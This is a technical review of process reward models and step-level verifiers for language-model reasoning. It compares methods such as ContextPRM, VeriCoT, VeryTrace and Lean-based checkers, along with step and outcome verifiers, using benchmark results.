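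GPT-4o-mini relabelled the solutions by looking at each pair of neighbouring steps. It marked a step as bad if the step misread the problem, contained a fallacy or contradiction, or took the solution in an irrelevant direction. It also marked factual and calculation errors as bad, so ContextPRM learns about correctness as well as context. Every step after the first bad one was automatically labelled bad, so the verifier has to reject some later steps because of an earlier error that may not appear in the text it is given.

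The new labels put the first error earlier in 43% of the solutions and marked an error in a quarter of the solutions previously labelled fully correct. The paper presents the new labels as a more precise standard, and they may be, since many of the old labels were wrong. But a labelling model that rejected too many steps would produce the same pattern.

On the VersaPRM test questions, ContextPRM improved on majority voting by an average of 6.5 points across nine categories far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy. VersaPRM improved on it by 2.2 points in the same comparison and by 3.3 in its own paper. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM. Like the VersaPRM results, these figures measure only how well the verifiers choose among answers.

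The two changes helped much more together than separately. In the nine categories, the new labels alone beat VersaPRM by 0.8 points and the new input format alone by 1.1, but together they beat it by 4.3. This makes some sense, because a verifier that is given only neighbouring steps needs labels that describe how those steps connect.

Verifiers trained on a single subject also transferred surprisingly well. Training on psychology alone gave an average gain of 3.6 points and training on philosophy alone 3.4, compared with 2.7 for VersaPRM with all its data. Training on history alone gave only 1.2. The paper concludes that verifiers learn more transferable skills from subjects that involve more logic. That fits philosophy, but it is less obvious that psychology or health (2.9) involves more logic than physics (1.7).

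The published examples suggest that ContextPRM still relies on factual knowledge. One solution contains the false claim that fatty acid oxidation requires biotin. ContextPRM gave this step a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it a nearly perfect 0.98. The claim fits its context, so rejecting it requires some knowledge of biochemistry.

In another example, whether the verifier was right depends on what counts as an error. The first statement in a solution about plant communities is true, according to the paper, but ContextPRM scored it 0.02. The paper counts this low score as a success because the statement leads the solution away from the question. If only false statements counted as errors, the score would be a false alarm.

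ContextPRM can also miss a wrong premise if the argument built on it is orderly. In one law question, one of three friends hits a sports fan with a bottle, and the fan sues the member of the group who had punched him earlier. The solution wrongly concludes that the fan can't win because he can't prove who used the bottle. He can win, because the three men were acting together. ContextPRM gave the mistaken step 0.98, and its score fell only at the conclusion, to 0.49. VersaPRM gave every step at least 0.89.

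### From mathematics to the actions of AI agents

GPRM provides some of the better evidence that the ability to find errors can transfer from mathematics to other tasks. It was trained only on mathematics, but Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also tested it on Agent Error Bench, where a verifier has to find the earliest mistake in a record of an AI agent's actions. The agents did household tasks in a text simulation, shopped on a simulated website or answered questions that required research.

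| Method | Earliest mistake located |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 with AgentDebug, a debugging method | 45% |
| GPRM-4B | 47% |
| GPRM-14B | 54% |

GPRM-14B did best on the research questions, at 67%, and worst on the household tasks, at 46%. Its four checks make sense for actions as well as equations, since an agent can also contradict its earlier actions or stray from its goal. But the verifier failed to locate almost half of the mistakes, and its success rate fell to 39% when it also had to name the part of the agent that had failed. It was also compared with GPT-4.1, which is an old model.

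## When is a specialised checker better?

A specialised checker tests for one kind of error or works in one subject. The strongest ones give a guarantee that no language model can match, but only for formal statements, such as equations, programs or logical formulas. They are therefore most useful when a step is already close to a formal statement and it is acceptable to leave other steps unchecked.

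| Checker | What a pass means | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code execution | The equation is true, or the program gives this output | Correct calculations with the wrong numbers or method |
| Entailment classifier | A trained model estimates that one text supports another | Conclusions that combine several earlier steps |
| Logic solver | The formula follows from the stated premises | Mistranslated steps, false premises, vague language |
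| Proof checker | The formal statement has a correct proof | Mistranslated statements, true statements without a proof |

### Four kinds of checker

A calculator is the simplest specialised checker. Vacareanu and colleagues used one to test the equations that their arithmetic prompt extracted. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a calculator misses. The problem is to add up the tenth terms of all whole-number sequences that start at 4, rise by a constant amount and contain both 24 and 34. The amount must divide both 20 and 30, so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10, and the tenth terms add up to 4 × 4 + 9 × 18 = 178.

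A calculator can confirm that equation and that 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18, but it can't confirm that the list of amounts is complete. A solver that left out the 10 would write 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 and then 4 × 3 + 9 × 8 = 84. Both equations are true, so the wrong answer would pass the calculator's check.

Entailment classifiers can't guarantee that their verdicts are correct, because those verdicts are learned estimates. In the REVEAL tests, the entailment classifier was the best verifier at checking facts and the worst at checking inferences, so it makes sense to use one to compare a claim with a passage, but not to judge an argument.

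A logic solver such as Z3 can prove that a conclusion follows from its premises. *Safe* (2025) describes earlier systems, such as LINC and Logic-LM, in which a language model translated whole problems into formal language and a symbolic program then solved them. *Safe* instead translates the steps of a finished solution so that a proof checker can test them.

Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every part of it follows by fixed rules. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the communities behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The conjecture takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so experts can check by hand that the formal statement matches it. Checking an ordinary reasoning chain this way requires a separate translation of every step into Lean.

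A failed proof attempt is much weaker evidence about an answer than a completed proof. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that an attempt can fail because the answer is wrong, the translation into Lean is malformed, Lean's library lacks a fact or the search runs out of time.

The rules of the problem can also differ from those of the checker. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025), Lean's verdicts on 187 logic questions matched 99.0% of the "true" answers but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. In these puzzles, any statement that a solver can't derive counts as false. If nothing in the puzzle implies that the cat is green, "the cat is green" is false, but Lean can't prove that the cat isn't green.

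A valid proof may also have little to do with the written steps. In an experiment from *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model wrote a Lean proof straight after its ordinary reasoning. The proofs received a reward only 13.77% of the time on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on a harder one. Those that compiled usually consisted of a single command telling Lean to find the proof automatically. Such a proof supports the conclusion but doesn't show whether the model's own argument was sound.

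### How a translation goes wrong

The ticket problem shows how one bad translation can both pass a wrong step and reject a right one. Tickets cost 40 dollars, and Mr. Benson gets 5% off each ticket beyond the tenth. For n tickets, where n is more than 10, the correct formula is

total = 40 × 10 + 38 × (n − 10)

Suppose that a language model translates the rule as "buyers of more than ten tickets get 5% off":

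total = 38 × n

Mr. Benson buys 12 tickets, and the solver now gives these verdicts:

| Step | Is it right? | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He pays 456 dollars | No | Follows from the premises |
| He pays 476 dollars | Yes | Contradicts the premises |

The solver's logic is correct in both cases. The error is in the translation, which the solver can't check because it never receives the original sentence.

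Real translations into Lean are often bad. Bourigault and colleagues used Lean to judge proposed answers to the MATH-500 competition problems. With a 7-billion-parameter translation model, the system proved an answer for only 28% of the problems. The researchers read the proofs and found that only about 43% were faithful to the problem. The rest proved something true but irrelevant, or a trivial identity of the form X = X.

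Even careful reviewers can struggle to judge whether a translation is faithful. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) re-examines 54 formal statements that compiled in Lean but failed a review. Four of them were proved equivalent in Lean to statements that human reviewers had accepted. In another case, the accepted version was about the Lebesgue integral, although the original sentence was about the Riemann integral, which is defined differently.

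Mistakes can also enter after the translation. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) uses a solver to test whether a model's output obeys its instructions. The system wrongly passed 23 outputs. Each time, GPT-4.1 had altered the output while copying it into the checker, and the altered text obeyed the instructions.

### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, present a method for checking reasoning about ordinary documents with a logic solver. They released a first version in November 2025. Their main example asks whether Charlie, whose birth year is 2005 and who lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. According to the source document, children qualify if they are under 21 and live with a parent. One step of the solution is "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023". VeriCoT handles it as follows:

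1. **Translation.** A language model writes the step in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The result is age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The model reuses names from earlier steps where it can and defines new ones where it must. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step untranslatable.
2. **First solver call.** Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts or follows from what VeriCoT has already established. Here it does neither, because the earlier step gives Charlie's birth year but not his age.
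3. **Premises.** The language model looks for missing premises in the question, the document and common sense. It proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and translates that too. VeriCoT drops any premise that conflicts with earlier statements.
4. **Second solver call.** Z3 tests the step again with the new premise. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. If it still didn't follow, VeriCoT would mark it ungrounded.
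5. **Judging the premises.** Optionally, a language model judges whether the document supports each premise taken from it and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable.

A chain passes only if every step follows from a consistent set of premises. This is a test of validity, not just of consistency.

The example also contains two slips that show how exact the formulas have to be. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction. But their premise sets only an upper limit of 18. The claim is consistent with that limit but doesn't follow from it, so the solver should find it unsupported. They also translate the conclusion, "Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023", as Qualifies(charlie), without the year. If the translator also dropped the year from "Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2040", that step would pass too, although he would be about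 35 by then.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), questions about US tax law (the SARA part of LegalBench) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). The last row of the table follows from the other three.

| | ProofWriter | LegalBench | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| Right answers, all chains | 75.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
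| Right answers, chains that passed | 94.1% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Right answers, chains that failed | 61% | 79% | 80% |

A pass is strong evidence that the answer is right on the logic puzzles, but it adds very little on the biomedical questions, where chains that failed had the right answer almost as often. Only about 86 biomedical chains passed, so even that small difference could be due to chance. Some of the failed chains with right answers did contain bad reasoning, so not all of them are false alarms.

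The share of chains that VeriCoT could formalise is at least as high as the pass rates, because a chain can be fully translated and still fail. Feng and colleagues show the share that could not be translated only in a chart, but they report that ungrounded steps were the most common problem.

In one example of an ungrounded step, a solution to a logic puzzle included the claim that the mouse was the only animal that ate another, although the puzzle also mentioned a rabbit that eats a dog. VeriCoT correctly rejected the step, even though the final answer was right and didn't depend on it. The rejection of a tax solution was closer to a false alarm. The solution contained the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT couldn't translate because the formulas it supports can't express possibility. The solution passed after the model deleted the remark.

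VeriCoT depends on finding unstated premises. Without that stage, pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 0.6% on LegalBench and 2.9% on BioASQ. But the stage also weakens the guarantee, because a language model supplies part of the argument. A language model prompted to judge these premises rated 87% to 96% of those taken from a text as supported by it, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones as acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT guarantees only that the translated reasoning follows from the translated premises, not that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

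They also gave the model the solver's error reports and let it revise its chains. Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. It rose by 1.4 points on LegalBench and 0.6 on BioASQ, and fell by 1.7 on ProofWriter.

### VeryTrace

Translating everything into logic leaves many chains unverified. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, use programs where they can and a language model for the rest. Their system works in five stages:

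1. A language model reads only the question and lists its facts, assumptions, constraints and goal. It doesn't see the solution, so it can't leave out a rule to make the solution look right.
2. A language model translates the solution into a small programming language. Each step cites its premises and is a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion.
3. A program checks that steps cite only earlier statements, redoes the calculations and tests every constraint that the translation expresses as code. In a robot-planning problem, for example, it can test after each move that the robot hasn't entered a blocked square.
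4. A language model judges the deductions, the assumptions, any constraints that remain in words and whether the conclusion follows.
5. If any check fails, the solver receives the location of the error and an explanation, and tries again. It gets up to five rounds.

In the ticket problem, the program would confirm that 12 × 38 = 456. To catch the misuse of the discount, VeryTrace would need to record the rule correctly in the first stage and apply it in a later check. The second stage also has a weakness, because the translator is instructed to add any assumptions the solution states to the list of givens. If a solution explicitly assumed a discount on every ticket, that mistake could end up on the list.

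Zhong and colleagues tested how much the programs helped by replacing their checks of calculations and constraints with a language model's judgement. They used Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking throughout. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after any revisions, and the share of calculation checks that a program carried out in the full system.

| Test | Model judgement only | With programs | Calculations checked by program |
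|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 83.3 | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| Robot planning, small worlds | 99.0 | 98.0 | 62.3 |
| Robot planning, medium worlds | 84.0 | 91.0 | 66.0 |
| Robot planning, large worlds | 77.0 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 67.9 | 69.4 | 2.8 |

The programs helped most in mathematics and longer plans, where there is a lot to compute. The evidence is modest, since the gain on AIME was only two problems out of 30. On CLUTRR, the language model did nearly all the checking in both versions.

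These figures measure whether the solver reached the right answer, not whether VeryTrace found the errors. To measure error detection, Zhong and colleagues ran a small test on the GSM8K part of *ProcessBench*. VeryTrace wrongly passed 9.7% of flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of sound ones. The harmonic mean of its success rates on the two groups is therefore 89.4%.

With only a prompt, o1-mini had a first-error F1 of 93.2% on the same set. This measure is harder because the verifier must also locate the error. The comparison is a little uncertain because VeryTrace's test may not have used all 400 solutions, but VeryTrace's added complexity doesn't seem to give an advantage on grade-school problems, which strong models can check unaided.

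### A different check for each subject

The plug-and-play verifier of Xu and colleagues, from November 2026, is a set of programs for training AI agents, with different checks for each subject. It does not use a language model as a judge.

| Subject | What the program checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from documents | The quoted sentence is in the cited source, and the claimed target matches the agent's search or answer | Whether the sentence really supports the answer |
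| Programming | Running the code again gives the recorded results | Inputs that the tests don't include |
| Questions about images | The cropped regions come from the original image, and the answer matches the agent's written claim | Whether the agent understood the image |
| Mathematics | The numerical equations are true | The method and any reasoning in words |

In one example, a balance has three apples and two plums on the left, and one apple and eight plums on the right, so an apple weighs as much as three plums. An agent that counted only six plums on the right would conclude that an apple weighs as much as two plums. It would still pass the check if it had cropped the image properly and written "2" in both its claim and its answer.

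When no check applies to a step, the verifier leaves the step out of its calculation. A check scores 0 if it fails or if its required evidence is missing. But if a whole solution contains nothing to check, it gets a process reward of zero, the same as one that failed every check.

A general verifier would score every step, including the argument that the amount must divide both 20 and 30. That score is useful if the verifier can judge divisibility arguments correctly, but the score alone doesn't show whether it can. The specialised verifier gives that argument no score, so a human reader at least knows to check it. A sensible compromise is to use a general verifier for the steps the specialised one leaves unscored, and to record which scores came from a program.

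Xu and colleagues compared their programs with a language-model judge as a source of training rewards. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with rewards for right answers alone, then with additional rewards from either the judge or the programs for good steps. The table gives the percentage of right answers after training.

| Test | Answer reward only | With model judge | With programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
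| AIME 2026 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 55.8 |
| HotpotQA (questions about documents) | 57.7 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.0 | 48.7 | 49.6 |
| MATH-Vision (questions about images) | 33.2 | 35.2 | 34.5 |

The HotpotQA result is the most convincing, since the programs beat the judge by about 140 questions out of 7,405. On AIME 2025, they led by one question. The judge did better on images, probably because it could assess what the agent said about a picture, as Xu and colleagues suggest. The judge was a fairly small model, with 9 billion parameters, so a stronger one might have matched the programs on the other tests. The experiment doesn't measure how many bad steps either method found.

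### Accuracy, coverage, cost and false alarms

Formal checks can still expose errors that the best general verifiers miss. *LeanPRM* (2026) tests four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on written proofs with step labels based on Lean. The models matched those labels exactly only 71.7% to 80.3% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be errors in the labels, because a language model had to confirm that each written proof matched its Lean version. The gap is still large enough to make Lean worth using on serious proofs.

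Low coverage can cancel out this advantage. In a MATH-500 experiment by Bourigault and colleagues, which tested final answers rather than steps, a solver made several attempts at each problem and Lean tried to prove the proposed answers. The leading proved answer was right 96% of the time when proofs covered most of the attempts, but only 20% of the time when they covered few. If 28 of 32 attempts agree on an answer that Lean can't prove, and two others give an answer that it can, a bad translation is a more likely explanation than 28 wrong attempts.

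Bourigault and colleagues therefore built a selector that accepts a proved answer only when coverage is high enough. It accepted about 21% of problems and was right on 93% of them. A much simpler rule, which accepted an answer without using Lean if the solver's attempts agreed strongly enough, accepted 89% of problems with 97% accuracy. A better translation model raised Lean's coverage to 79% of problems, and the selector then accepted about 48% with 98% accuracy. On problems like these, agreement between attempts is therefore nearly as reliable as the selector and can be used to accept far more answers.

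Most of the computation goes to the language models that translate a step into a formal statement. A calculator or solver then needs little computation to check a short step. In *JURY-RL* (2026), which uses Lean, a model writes up to 8 translations for one verdict, a second model checks them and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. Each model has 32 billion parameters, and each output can be up to 32,768 tokens long, so the translations and proofs alone could take nearly 800,000 tokens. A trained classifier generates no text. VeryTrace falls between the two, but its computation grows with the number of steps, and each revision requires a new translation.

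False alarms depend on how much work the writer must do for the translation. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check proofs written in ordinary language. Experts judged 56 of 137 such proofs fully correct. The system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to pass 27% of the correct proofs. It passed very few of the flawed ones. The system suits a mathematician who wants to be sure of a result and can rewrite a rejected step, but it would be a poor automatic filter for a model's answers because it would discard many correct ones.

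A solver doesn't always cause more false alarms, though. In the tests of whether outputs obeyed their instructions, each alternative method had a high rate (around 10%) of either false alarms or wrongly passed outputs. The solver-based system made far fewer mistakes of both kinds. Of its 18 false alarms, 12 came from requirements about meaning, which GPT-4.1 had to judge without the solver.

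## Is checking each step better than judging the whole solution?

Step scores have three advantages over a single verdict. Most obviously, they can show where a solution fails. An outcome verifier can't do this reliably, even if it scores the solution again after every step. In two worked examples from *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang et al.), such scores fluctuated and had little relation to which steps were correct.

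A step verifier can also work while the solver is still writing. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompted monitor that stops the solver at the first bad step and lets about 98% of valid chains continue.

The third advantage is catching right answers reached by bad reasoning. In an experiment in *PRIME* (2026), one training reward required only a right answer, and the other also required sound reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 37.1% with the first reward and 41.7% with the second. This is good evidence for checking the reasoning, but a verifier could do that without giving each step its own score.

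### Four verifiers trained alike

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared step and outcome verifiers directly. They trained four kinds of verifier on the same base models:

| Verifier | What it produces | What its labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome classifier | One score for the solution | Whether the final answer is right |
| Step classifier | A score for each step, of which the lowest counts | Whether each step is right, up to the first error |
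| Generative outcome verifier | A written check that ends in one yes or no | Whether the final answer is right |
| Generative step verifier | A written verdict on each step up to the first error, then a yes or no | Whether each step is right, up to the first error |

QwQ-32B generated the training checks for both generative verifiers, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. At test time, each verifier generates several checks of a solution, and the solution's score is the average probability of "yes" across these checks.

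The generative outcome verifier is prompted to grade the solution, "verifying correctness step by step". But nobody labels its remarks about individual steps, and it can still approve a solution after finding a mistake. Since both generative verifiers read the steps, the experiment compares two ways of supervising and combining checks.

In mathematics, the verifiers were trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The step classifier generally beat the outcome classifier, which did worse than a majority vote when built on the smallest base model. Both generative verifiers beat the classifiers, and the outcome version did slightly better than the step version. Step supervision was therefore better in mathematics only among the classifiers. Even the outcome verifiers benefited from step labels there, because the team counted a training solution as correct only if all its steps were correct.

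### Results across 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues used the VersaPRM data, which covers 14 subjects, for the wider test. The table shows how often each verifier, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, picked a correct answer from 16 solutions.

| Solver | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Step classifier | Generative outcome | Generative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
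| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The generative outcome verifier did best with every solver and didn't fall notably behind in any subject. On average, it beat majority voting by 10 points and the other verifiers by almost 4. With the strongest solver, it beat majority voting by 4 points, while the classifiers barely improved on it.

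Lee and colleagues describe the generative step verifier as uncompetitive, which is fair when there are few solutions to choose from. With four solutions, it averaged 60.9%, compared with 62.1% for the step classifier and 62.5% for the outcome classifier. But with 16, it had caught up with both.

They then tested the same verifiers, without retraining, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), medical questions (MedQA) and law exams (LEXam). The generative outcome verifier did best in science. In medicine and law, both generative verifiers clearly beat the classifiers. The generative outcome verifier did better than the generative step verifier on solutions by SmolLM3-3B and about as well on those by Gemma. The medical and legal results cover only these two solvers, because the other solvers did worse than random guessing.

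The generative outcome verifier was also the slowest. It took 0.057 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either classifier. The generative step verifier was faster, at 0.031 seconds, because it stops at the first error it finds.

### Why long solutions are a problem

Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the weak results of step verifiers outside mathematics. One is that small errors accumulate. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, and rejects any solution with a rejected step. The share of flawless solutions it passes falls quickly with length:

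| Steps | Calculation | Flawless solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98⁵ | 90% |
| 20 | 0.98²⁰ | 67% |
| 50 | 0.98⁵⁰ | 36% |

An outcome verifier makes only one decision, however long the solution is. A step verifier judges every step, so a long, sound solution has more chances to get a low score by mistake than a short, wrong one. When the task is to choose between solutions, these false alarms do the most harm if the solutions differ in length.

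Lee and colleagues also prove a version of this for verifiers that multiply step scores. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so errors in the logarithms of the step scores add up. If those errors have an average variance of at least σ² per step, then for a solution of T steps

expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T

Here k is how many steps apart two errors can be and still be correlated, and ρ limits how much they can cancel out. If σ² is 0.04, k is 2 and ρ is 0.005, the bound is 0.1 for 5 steps and 1.0 for 50.

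The upper bound proved for outcome verifiers doesn't depend on solution length. But the proof assumes that the variance of an outcome verifier's error stays below a fixed limit at every length, and this assumption is very close to the conclusion. Longer solutions may well be harder to judge as a whole too. The theorem is also about the product of step scores, while the step classifier in the experiments used the minimum.

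The measurements partly support this. As solutions got longer, both step verifiers became worse than the outcome verifiers at predicting whether the answer was right. Lee and colleagues also compared each verifier's gain over majority voting with the average solution length in each of 14 subjects. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative step verifier, −0.06 for the step classifier, 0.32 for the outcome classifier and 0.40 for the generative outcome verifier. With so few subjects, chance could easily explain all of these except the first.

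### Noisy step labels

Their other explanation is label quality. For multiple-choice questions, software can label the final answer almost perfectly, but a language model labelled the steps and probably mislabelled about a quarter of the solutions. To test the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K. This made the step classifier much worse but had little effect on the generative step verifier.

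They think the generative step verifier has a different problem, caused by filtering its training data. The filter keeps a written check only if it agrees with the label on every step up to the first error, which is harder for long solutions. It kept only 28.0% of the checks, compared with 51.1% for the generative outcome verifier. In engineering, it kept 13.5%.

The step filter therefore removed many long solutions. The team measured the effect with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from each training solution to match the lengths in the test set. This distance was 0.2 before filtering, 0.5 after the outcome filter and 3.1 after the step filter. The generative step verifier also gained less over majority voting in subjects where the distance was larger (a correlation of −0.63).

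An attempted fix casts some doubt on this explanation. A looser filter raised the share of surviving checks to 45.5% and cut the distance to 2.0, but the generative step verifier's accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash also raised it to 64.8%. The generative outcome verifier reached 70.0% in the same test. Either the fixes were too mild or something else matters more, possibly the amount of training data, since the generative outcome verifier was trained on 171,780 checks and the step version on 94,156.

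The 14-subject result thus reflects the quality of the labels as well as the choice between checking steps and judging whole solutions. An experiment by Jia and colleagues on data from the same source suggests that noisy step labels still help find errors. A classifier trained on them reached a first-error F1 of 49.5%, compared with 46.0% for one trained only on whether each solution contained an error. The test labels came from the same model as the training labels, which probably favoured the classifier trained on step labels.

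### Solutions that correct themselves

Step verifiers often learn from data in which every step after the first error is labelled wrong. This is a problem when solvers correct their own mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested their verifiers on the 15.3% of *ProcessBench* solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Both step verifiers did particularly badly at recognising that these answers were right. A larger base model made the outcome verifiers better at this and the step verifiers worse.

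When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome verifiers approved far fewer of the right answers, so the verifiers weren't simply recognising familiar answers.

The Qwen team used these same 521 solutions to test whether verifiers can find bad reasoning behind a right answer. A verifier that rejects one of them because of its wrong step fails the test by Lee and colleagues but may pass the Qwen team's. The results don't conflict, because the first test measures whether a verifier can tell if the answer is right, and the second measures whether it can find where the reasoning first goes wrong.

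Lee and colleagues call these solutions "aha" chains, after the moment when a model realises its mistake, but many of them probably contain no such moment. Most of the models that wrote them were ordinary 2024 models that rarely checked their own work, so some of the right answers must have come from lucky guesses or errors that cancelled out.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how step verifiers judge self-correction. It divided solutions with right answers into those without errors and those in which the solver had made a mistake and fixed it. The table shows how many of each kind three of these verifiers accepted.

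| Verifier | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

They propose two rules for labelling the steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on the error is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. In the ticket problem, where the discount applies only after the tenth ticket, the rules would work like this:

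| Step | First-error rule | Rules of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A discounted ticket costs 38 dollars | Right | Right |
| 2. Twelve tickets cost 12 × 38 = 456 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3. So he owes 456 dollars | Wrong | Wrong (propagation) |
| 4. Wait, only two tickets get the discount, so it's 400 + 76 = 476 | Wrong | Right (cessation) |
| 5. He owes 476 dollars | Wrong | Right |

A language model applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training samples for a new 7-billion-parameter verifier. When this verifier chose among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best verifier. On the 2024 AIME competition, it tied for first with 8 right answers out of 30.

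The new labels help choose answers only if the rule for combining step scores allows a solution to recover from a mistake. Yang and colleagues used the score of the last step, which can be high after a repair. Using the lowest step score would still penalise the solution for step 2, however well it ended.

In a check of individual steps from 800 solutions, the Qwen verifier accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. It may therefore have accepted so many self-corrected solutions partly because it missed the errors, rather than because it recognised the corrections. The new verifier accepted 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct.

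Jia and colleagues instead suggest removing whatever the solver has retracted and scoring only the argument that remains. Software would keep a graph of which conclusions depend on which, and update it as the solver adds or withdraws claims. If the estimated chance of error fell after a step, that step probably fixed something. They haven't tested this, and it would require detecting retractions reliably, which is hard because solvers often abandon an idea without explicitly withdrawing it.

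### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests whether verifiers can find every error in a long chain. It contains 1,236 chains by early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and GPT-4 divided them into sections that each deal with one subtask, about 16 per chain. Annotators with postgraduate degrees marked whether each section was correct and useful, and whether it contained a successful reflection on earlier work.

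About 68% of the reflections were useless, and 27% of the sections were redundant. A verifier therefore can't rely on a phrase like "wait, let me check that" to signal a correction.

The test score is the F1 for finding wrong sections, averaged over chains. These are some of the results from early 2025:

| Verifier | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 30.9 |
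| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 28.4 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained | 26.4 |

The result for o1-mini is surprising because the same model had a first-error F1 of 87.9% on *ProcessBench*. Being good at finding the first error in a short solution doesn't seem to make a model good at finding every error in a long one. All these models are now old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

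Most models found calculation errors more easily than strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Models were also worse at judging their own reasoning chains than those of other models, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 36% lower on its own.

Reading a long text in pieces can make individual verdicts more reliable, even if combining the verdicts causes problems. On DeltaBench, prompted models, which read the whole chain at once, did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models scored lower overall but stayed about as accurate on the longer chains. These results don't necessarily contradict the argument that step verifiers suffer most from length. In DeltaBench, each section gets its own verdict, so a false alarm in one section doesn't affect the others, whereas in the experiments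 by Lee and colleagues, one low step score could make a whole solution fail.

### Learning to check steps from final answers

A verifier can also learn to find bad steps without training on labeled steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an analysis of a solution, label each step, and then judge whether the whole solution was correct. The reward was 1 if this final judgment was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model had labeled the steps.

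Even so, training on 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's F1 score for finding the first error on *ProcessBench* from 60.3% to 85.2%. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, which were only prompted, scored 79.4% and 79.3%, and the older o1-mini still had the highest score.

Fan and colleagues explain that a model needs to check the steps to judge the solution reliably, so rewarding good verdicts also rewards careful checking. They express this as a lower bound on how much information the written analysis contains about which steps are correct:

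information about steps ≥ U − E − L

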